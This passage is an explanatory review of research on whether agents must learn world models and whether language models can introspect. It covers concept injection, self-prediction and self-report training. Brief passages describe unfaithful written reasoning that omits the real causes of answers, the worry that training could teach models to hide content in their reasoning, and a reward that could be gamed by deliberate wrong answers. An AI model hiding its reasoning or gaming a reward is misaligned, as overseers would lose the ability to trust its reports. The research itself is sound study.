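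In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a button turns a light green with probability 0.7. The agent has to press it ten times, and its first action commits it to getting green either at most r times or more than r times. If r is 6, "at most" succeeds only 35% of the time, so a perfect agent chooses "more than". If r is 7, "at most" succeeds 62% of the time, so the agent switches. A switch at 7 means that the probability of green is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 presses and a switch at 70, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the options are almost equally good, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole model.

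Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that are good only on average and act partly at random. Nayebi treats predictions as bets. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8, an agent that picks the wrong side a fraction w of the time has a success rate that is a fraction 0.75w below the best possible. An average shortfall of 3% on such bets means the agent picks the wrong side 4% of the time. But if the better side wins with probability 0.51, an agent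 can pick the wrong side every time and still fall short by only 4%. Good performance therefore requires accurate predictions only where wrong ones would substantially lower the agent's success rate.

Nayebi also covers agents that cannot see the whole state, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each very likely to win. The agent must distinguish the histories in its memory, or it will often lose after at least one of them. Even perfect betting may reveal only whether each probability is above or below 50%. To recover the probabilities themselves, one has to let the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with different odds.

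### Why a narrow task escapes

The guarantee does not hold when every goal concerns only the next step. If one button gives green with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4, an agent that needs green on the next press only has to prefer the first button. It would have the same preference if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, no useful limits on the transition probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour.

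Looking further ahead does not help much if the agent has only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a single reward over time. If all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, learning the best policy for n states and m actions gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

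An agent with one fixed goal can succeed with only a list of the best action in each state. For 20 states and five actions, that list takes about 46 bits, whereas a full model of the environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. The agent's designer, or the search that produced the agent, may have needed far more information to find the list.

### Agents that cope with a changed environment

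A task can also be broad because the environment changes while the goal stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, without affecting the environment. Someone changes part of the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but does not let it retrain. The agent has to decide well after every local change to any variable, and after random mixtures of these changes.

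Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all problems in which such changes can alter the best decision, the agent's decisions determine a causal model of everything that affects its score. The model specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly. The proof again relies on finding switching points, here the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

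Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Training did not require similar knowledge of the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues studied, because signs of which hospital an image came from were useful throughout. To stay accurate however the hospitals' pneumonia rates changed, a detector would have to separate those signs from signs of disease.

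Pursuing many goals in one environment requires different knowledge from coping with changes to that environment. Suppose infection and fever always appear in the same time step. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment if it can predict how its actions change the two together, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if someone intervenes on one of them, for example by giving every patient a drug that lowers fever.

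### What it means to contain a model

These theorems concern the information in an agent's behaviour, not the form it takes inside the agent. A vast table could list the right action for every goal and every history. The button procedure would work on this table, so by the theorem the table contains a world model, although it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof does not show that an agent uses its model, for example to plan.

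*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that a probe can detect in a neural network from features that the network uses. Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", but they put the word in quotation marks and define it as having learned a causal model.

A table of answers is impractical for a broad task, because the number of goals grows exponentially with their depth. A network with a limited number of weights would probably have to compute most of its answers from something more compact. The theorems do not prove this or show how well organised the computation would be.

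### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) investigated that organisation using networks that draw pictures, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. The originals came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images much as people breed dogs. A small network draws each image by taking every pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and computing the pixel's colour.

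A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. The program then mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and showed the next generation. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from. Nobody set a target, but visitors found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull.

Each neuron inside such a network also produces a number for every pixel, so researchers can draw its output as a picture. The picture captures the neuron's behaviour over all possible inputs, which nobody can do for a neuron in a language model. The pictures from successive layers show how the network builds up the final image.

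Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into standard layers without changing what it computes. They gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel in a 256-by-256 image. After 100,000 steps, the second network's output looked like the same skull.

In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the neurons' pictures in an early layer and persists through later ones, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. A neuron is symmetric if it gives the same output at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, and any neuron that uses only this output is also symmetric. In the trained network, the hidden neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves match only in the final image.

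Changing one weight at a time and redrawing the image makes the difference between the Picbreeder and trained skull networks easier to see. In the Picbreeder skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In a Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorts the whole image and nearly always breaks the symmetry.

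Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one shared part could do, such as drawing each side of the face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the size of an apple also changes its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. Kumar and colleagues compare the fractured entangled kind to spaghetti code and the unified factored kind to clean, modular software.

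### What made the difference?

Gradient descent is one of several differences between the two searches. People chose every parent in Picbreeder, and people tend to like symmetry. They were also free to follow whatever looked interesting. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull. The evolved network started small and grew, so new neurons could build on existing regularities, whereas the trained network was full size from the start.

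Kumar and colleagues attribute fractured representations mainly to searching for a single fixed target. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder to reproduce its images, but without human selection. The resulting networks had far more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a search can produce untidy networks without a gradient, although size is only indirect evidence of a fractured representation. Kumar and colleagues therefore refer to "conventional SGD" and leave open whether gradient descent would do better without a fixed target.

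They also tested whether the disorder appeared only because they had looked at neurons one at a time, since a tidy feature could be spread across many of them. When they looked at the main directions of variation in each layer instead, the trained skull's pictures were only slightly more orderly. Changing groups of weights in random directions still distorted the trained skull, while the evolved one kept its symmetry. Trained networks with a more standard type of neuron were also disorderly.

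The evidence is still narrow. It comes from three images (the skull, a butterfly and the apple) and depends largely on judging pictures by eye. The authors chose which weight changes to show in the paper, though they published the complete set.

The task also did not favor representing symmetry. Drawing the two halves separately gave the same loss as drawing them together, and training covered every pixel of the image, so the network never had to predict anything new. A network trained to draw thousands of different skulls might do so more efficiently by representing what they share. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it, so the comparison shows what can happen on a very narrow task but does not establish what usually happens on a broad one.

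The argument that large models are fractured, with separate circuits for the same operation, rests mainly on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. This kind of error could come from separate circuits for adding different things, or from misreading the question before a shared circuit does the sum. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons to add months, hours and plain numbers, which is evidence against fracture in at least one case.

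Later work has developed the idea more than it has tested the original result. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates it in causal terms, arguing that two networks can give the same outputs on all the observed data and still make different predictions about what would happen after an intervention. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes experiments, including one with images of simple three-dimensional shapes, that measure success on a training task separately from how well the representation transfers to new tasks. These experiments address the practical question more directly than the skull example does, because they test whether a network's organisation affects what it can learn next.

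### Board games, street maps and orbits

Networks that predict sequences provide a harder test, because they have to handle sequences that were not in their training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network similar to a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network was given neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. As Richens and Everitt recount, researchers found the state of the board in its activations. When they changed those activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even if that board could not have occurred in the training games. The network therefore represents the board in the full sense.

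Later analyses found that the network works out the state of the board using many local rules. Kumar and colleagues quote one that applies only if a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. A person would learn one rule for capturing pieces and apply it anywhere on the board. Kumar and colleagues count the network's use of local rules as evidence of fracture. But these rules feed into a shared representation of the board, so the network can be unified at that level even if its rules are fractured.

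Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. They trained networks on the turns in New York taxi journeys. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction, and should distinguish between routes that end at different junctions. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns but often failed these tests, and the street maps reconstructed from their output contained impossible streets. When the researchers forced detours at about 1% of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random walks through the city handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random walks include the kinds of wrong turn that a detour causes.

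In 2025, Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to physics. They trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' paths well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They did not get Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas.

This is good evidence that the network did not reuse Newton's law for the new task, but weaker evidence that it had no model of orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and a network can predict a path from its shape alone. Further training may also fail to reveal something a network already represents. The taxi results are harder to dismiss, because a detour tests the original task of finding a legal route to the destination. They also fit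 the theorems, since a network trained only on efficient routes gains little from representing what happens after a wrong turn.

### What the task, the data and the search each contribute

The range of tasks has the clearest effect, because it determines whether success without a model is possible. The range has to be wide in the situations where a wrong prediction would hurt performance. A large number of examples does not make a model necessary if they all allow the same shortcut. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Language models face an enormous variety of tasks, so they probably need models of many things, but the theorems don't identify which ones. Nobody can check that a language model meets a performance bound across all the relevant goals.

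The training data determine which of these demands the search encounters and whether it can meet them. Medical records can show that a disease and a symptom occur together without showing which causes the other. Without data from interventions, or an extra assumption that settles the direction of causation, even unlimited records of this kind do not guarantee good decisions after a change. Richens and Everitt therefore caution that rewarding a network for coping with change favors learning a causal model but does not ensure that the network can learn one.

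The kind of search matters most when several solutions score equally well. A bias towards simple functions can lead to a compact solution, and Picbreeder's visitors favoured symmetry when no score required it. But the skull comparison can't show how much the gradient contributed, because it changed too many other things. A fairer test would use the same starting networks, the same opportunities to grow and the same sequence of targets, and change only the method of adjusting the weights.

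Broad tasks may also fail to determine how a network is organised. Nayebi proves that two agents that perform almost perfectly on the same tests, and make no unnecessary distinctions, must distinguish the same situations in memory. But one agent could compute those distinctions with a single general rule, and the other with hundreds of local ones.

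## Tests of whether language models can report how they work

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the method taught in school, but researchers found that it had used a different one. Even a correct explanation could have come from a textbook. A good test therefore needs a question that a model can answer correctly only by drawing on its own internal states. Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier when they studied people.

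### How well people explain their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. *Stranger than Fiction* uses this study as an example of confabulation, in which a person answers a question without knowing the answer and without meaning to deceive.

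Nisbett and Wilson also retell a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at the same time. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

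Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, not by observing the process behind them. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause happens to be plausible. If this is correct, an accurate explanation is not evidence of introspection, meaning direct access to one's own mental processes.

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. They estimated from the choices how much each attribute had counted, then compared these estimates with what people reported. The correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.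 Other participants, who saw all of one person's choices and earned money for accuracy, judged that person's priorities less accurately than the person did.

The two sets of results are compatible because most people think about size when choosing a home, but hardly anyone thinks about where a pair of stockings lies on a table.

### Two conditions for introspection

The comparison with observers tests for privileged access, because the observers saw the same choices but had no access to the person's internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation. A second-order state represents something about a first-order state, which in turn represents something about the task. When a model labels a review as angry, the internal states it uses are about the review, so the label is not introspective.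 A report such as "my answer was a guess" would be introspective if it came from a state that represented how the model produced the answer.

Accurate reports can't show that a model meets this second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly reliable, and it uses information that isn't in the prompt, but it doesn't monitor anything in their sense. Researchers have to look inside the model to rule out such a mechanism. Singh and colleagues accept that some philosophers define introspection less strictly and treat self-knowledge as a kind of inference.

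A model might correctly report that it tends to take risks without representing anything about the computation that produces its risky answers, just as a shopper might learn that she usually picks the item on the right without knowing why. Far more of the positive results for language models concern a model's tendencies than the computation behind them.

### Models that predict their own answers

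Binder, Chua and colleagues made the best-known early test of privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict how it would respond to a prompt without producing the response, and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses. Both learned from the same examples of the first model's behaviour, but the first model's predictions were more accurate.

A model could do this by simulating itself: computing its response internally and reading off the requested feature. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would give the model privileged access to its answers but not to the process behind them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song, Hu and Mahowald, raises two further objections. The models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, and the comparison did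 not control for how similar the two models were. This matters because similar models predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. When Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, they found no privileged access to knowledge of language in the models they tested.

Newer models predict their own behaviour fairly well without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked roughly a dozen models questions such as what the fifth word of their answer would be, without letting them write anything out first. On average, a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did. But the other models had not learned from examples of that behaviour, so this comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues'.

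Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT 5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without written reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer than its immediate choices to what it chose after reasoning. Asking for a prediction may make the model consider more of the dilemma, which is a simpler explanation than knowledge of its own future decisions. In Qwen3-32B, a different model, asking for a prediction spread attention over more of the text.

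### Models that report what they have learned to prefer

In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, so they knew where the models' habit came from. The examples didn't describe the habit, but the models described themselves correctly when asked.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues extended this method to detailed preferences. They invented a type of choice for each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose which flat to buy. Each character's preferences were set by five random decision weights (not network weights) between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, with both attributes measured from 0 to 1. The largest flat with the highest ceiling scores 80 − 40 = 40. The smallest flat with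 the same ceiling scores 80, so Macbeth buys that one.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed them the decision weights. They then estimated the models' actual decision weights from new choices, and in separate conversations asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 is modest and accounts for about 29% of the variation.

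Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* warns that when introspection training makes people's reports more accurate, the cause may be better inference about themselves instead of better introspective access. Plunkett and colleagues leave open a similar possibility, that training on the choices taught the models to choose small flats and, separately, to describe Macbeth as liking them. The reports would then be accurate even if they did not depend on whatever drives the choices.

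### Accurate reports that arrive late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated that question with open models, whose internals they could examine. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the characters' choices alone. In one run with the version that has 32 billion weights, the model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices:

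| Checkpoint | Choices v. intended preferences | Reports v. actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. The choices improved a little between the two checkpoints and the reports improved much more, although nothing in the training rewarded accurate reports. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and the correlations for reports ended up negative in the versions with four and eight billion weights. A Gemma model with 31 billion weights also learned to report accurately, but without the long delay, so the delay depends on the model or the training.

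Atkinson and colleagues then removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer and found that the preferences were five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the first. They suggest that preferences have to be available early enough for the model's existing machinery to put them into words. In a second experiment that supports this, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights reported poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

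They also compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the models that reported accurately, but on layer 49 in those that did not.

This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices can draw on the same stored information, which Plunkett and colleagues could not establish from behaviour. But it does not meet the second-order condition. A model could store the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings, much as it stores the capital of France. It could then use that fact both to choose a flat and to answer a question about Macbeth, without any state that represents the act of choosing.

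### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also change a model's internal state while it runs, without training it, and ask whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the activations that correspond to a concept such as "all caps", he recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

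The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so no one could tell from it whether a concept had been injected. When Lindsey used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that the commercial models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

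Lindsey designed the question to rule out a trivial kind of success. If he had injected "love" and asked what the model was thinking about, the injection could have pushed the word "love" into the answer without the model detecting anything about its own state. Answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts requires a step beyond producing the injected word. The models also reported the injection before they had written anything they could have inferred it from.

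In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense. The model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations, not just the text, to judge whether the word was its own.

Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail and may invent many details of their reports. For example, the experiment cannot confirm a model's description of an injected thought as "overly intense".

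### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model, detects an injected concept. Some features in its later layers act as gates that favour the answer "no" by default. In the layers just after the injection, the concept activates other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but they all act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

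Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concepts merely push the model towards saying yes. If detection depended on a single direction in the activations, adding a vector and subtracting it could not both trigger a "yes". For pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, adding and subtracting both triggered a "yes" in 23.3% of cases. The circuit is therefore more elaborate than the size rule that Singh and colleagues imagine, but it may be the same kind of mechanism, a set of detectors for unusual activations connected to a switch.

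### Noticing an injection without knowing what it was

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but named only 13.9% correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more often than any other wrong word.

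Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The injection continues while the model writes, and in their view the right word appears only when the injection makes it likely enough to replace the default guess.

Two further results fit this account. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, especially for injections in later layers. Right guesses also appeared later in the response than wrong ones, at about 43 words compared with 12 for injections at layer 35. Nisbett and Wilson described a similar process in people, who give a plausible explanation for a change when they can't observe its cause.

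Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these responses, so the effect holds at that setting. At many other layers, however, it reported that a different model had received an injection as often as it reported receiving one itself.

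### Simpler explanations

Singh and colleagues added a third condition, "gaslight", to Lindsey's experiment. They injected no concept and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only between an injection and no injection, they reproduced Lindsey's pattern but often classified the gaslight prompts as injections. With "manipulation through the text" as a third option, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

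The result counts against the claim that these models recognise interference with their activations as interference. It counts less against the weaker claim that they notice an unusual internal state, because a gaslight prompt also changes the activations. Similarly, a person can feel dizzy without knowing whether a drug or a fever is causing it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. But they argue that the experiment gives no evidence of such monitoring, because a general sensitivity to oddity explains the answers equally well.

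Singh and colleagues' criticism of another kind of test is more damaging. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing labelled examples, the model could label new sentences well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it had access to its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them, and these classifiers did at least as well as the model. When Singh's team based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

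They found the same weakness in a test of whether models can report conflicts between what they know and what a prompt claims, for example that Rome is the capital of France. A classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", had an accuracy of 0.50 on one version of the task, compared with a published figure of 0.46 for Llama 3 70B. The task therefore doesn't require privileged access, although a model might still use it.

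### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can fail to report a change even when the change can be detected from its activations. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet simple probes fitted to the activations of two of the models detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained to make this kind of report correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

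Qwen2.5-7B never varied its yes-or-no answer, but it gave lower confidence after an alteration. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar trace in their larger models. When these models answered "no" after an injection, their middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as without an injection, but the late layers reversed this. Model size and the kind of intervention probably explain much of the difference between Ferrara's negative result and the positive ones.

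Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a probe could detect inside a model with what the model could report at different points in pretraining. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the correct sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at the chance level of 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

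The probe scored 37.2% even on the network with its random starting weights, compared with 11.3% for the same procedure with shuffled labels. The network's layout alone can therefore carry some trace of the change to the end of the prompt. This makes the model's later success weaker evidence of introspection than it looks, because the model only has to learn to use a signal that is already easy to read. That success is also fragile, since the finished model found the right sentence only 37.7% of the time when Rubin and colleagues made an alteration of the same relative size at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

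### Training models to explain their activations

Since the information is there, developers could train models to report it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe what a feature inside Llama 3.1 8B responds to. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The correct descriptions came from automated interpretability tools. Li and colleagues then compared Llama's descriptions of itself with those of other models that had received the same training:

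| Explainer | Features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The first column shows how closely the descriptions match the correct ones. The second shows how well descriptions of complete activations, which the training had not covered, predict where those activations occur in text. A perfect score in either column is 100.

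Llama explains itself better than Qwen or the much larger 70B Llama can explain it. But its close relatives explain it about as well as it does, so the advantage seems to come from sharing an internal code, not from being the same model. The 70B model's results support this. It scored 12.6 on complete activations until Li and colleagues fitted a formula that translated the smaller model's activations into its format, which raised the score to 33.8.

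The experiment also differs from introspection in the everyday sense. The researchers extract an activation and include it in the explainer's input, so the explainer interprets an activation it is given rather than observing its own computation as it happens. This difference may matter little to people who want to understand models. Li and colleagues needed less than 1% of the training data to match the copying method, which suggests that trained explainers could save a lot of labour.

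### Does written reasoning reflect the process behind the answer?

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is B". If removing the hint changes the answer, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Li and colleagues and Ferrara cite studies by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that written reasoning can systematically misstate or omit the causes of an answer. Ferrara also cites work on DeepSeek-R1 that found the opposite, where the reasoning contained politically sensitive information that the final answer left out.

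Written reasoning is therefore useful but incomplete evidence. Plunkett and colleagues point out that these studies measure what models mention spontaneously, not what they could report if asked. They also describe a common worry that training directly on written reasoning would teach models to hide things in it. They suggest that training models to report accurately on themselves could make their reasoning more faithful without that risk, but none of these studies has tested this. Ferrara recommends checking a model's written reasoning against measurements of its activations before relying on it for oversight. His experiments support this only indirectly, because they involved artificial changes to activations rather than ordinary reasoning.

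### When training produces self-knowledge

Training selects for self-knowledge only where it affects the score. If human raters mark down confident errors, for example, a model scores higher when it can tell which answers it is likely to get wrong. Ordinary training never checks whether the model knows how it does addition, so that knowledge would not raise its score.

Self-knowledge can still appear as a by-product of training, as it did in Atkinson and colleagues' late checkpoint. In a simple case, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer each of 500 prompts with a particular, randomly chosen word. Afterwards the model was better at predicting the first word of its answer, although the training included no questions that asked for such predictions. The link it had learned between a prompt and a word evidently carried over to questions about that prompt.

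The ability to detect injected concepts is also a by-product of training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage of its training. After pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, the model could not distinguish injections from control trials. It could first do so after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

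In a smaller training run with 5,000 pairs, DPO made the model report a thought 14.4 percentage points more often with an injection than without. Imitating only the preferred answers made it do so 13.5 points less often. Shuffling the pairs removed nearly all the benefit, while leaving out any one subject area did not. The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter, but nobody has explained why it would produce a detector for injections.

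Training can also suppress reports of an ability that a model has. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that causes refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The most direct approach is to make self-knowledge part of the score. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, did this with evolution strategies (ES). In one conversation, they asked each perturbed network a factual question. In another, they asked whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both responses:

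| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

With this table, a correct answer never scores lower than a wrong one. If Park and colleagues had rewarded only agreement between the two responses, a network could have scored perfectly by giving wrong answers on purpose and always claiming ignorance. They chose ES because backpropagation cannot work through two separate conversations. A method like REINFORCE could in principle use the same score, since it also treats the reward as just a number.

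Agreement by itself is a misleading measure of success. Gemini 3 Flash said it knew the answer to 96% of the questions and was right on 93%, so the two responses usually agreed, but a "yes" gave little information about any particular question. Park and colleagues therefore used d′, a sensitivity measure that compares how often a model says "yes" when its answer is right with how often it does so when its answer is wrong. It is zero if the two rates are equal.

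In the reported results, Qwen2.5 3B originally claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, a d′ of 0.29. After training, it claimed to know 71% and 31%, a d′ of 1.02. Across five open models, d′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after. The models also became better at judging their knowledge of invented facts they had learned before this training, which makes it less likely that they were only recognising familiar topics.

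Park and colleagues could score these reports because they had the correct answers to check them against. To reward a model for describing its method accurately, developers would already need to know the method, but interpretability tools have identified the method for only a small part of what a large model does.

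## Does a blind origin mean a lack of understanding?

Some people conclude that neural networks understand nothing without testing their self-reports or examining their activations. They argue from the way the networks came about:

1. The search that sets the weights has no grasp of the task.
2. It keeps whatever scores well, whatever method produces the score.
3. So the network it produces need not grasp the task either.

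The first step is true of every search procedure, from guess and check to gradient descent. The second is loosely worded, since gradient descent doesn't try out networks and keep the best, but the argument only requires that the search respond to the score alone. The conclusion follows, and real cases support it. For example, the evolved network that alternated between eating and not eating scored well without understanding which objects were food.

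The premises don't support the stronger conclusion, which people often draw, that the network *does not* grasp the task. Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition first memorised its training examples and later calculated answers with trigonometry. A single run of gradient descent produced both methods, and both premises were true throughout. The network's origin therefore can't show which method it was using, let alone whether either amounts to understanding.

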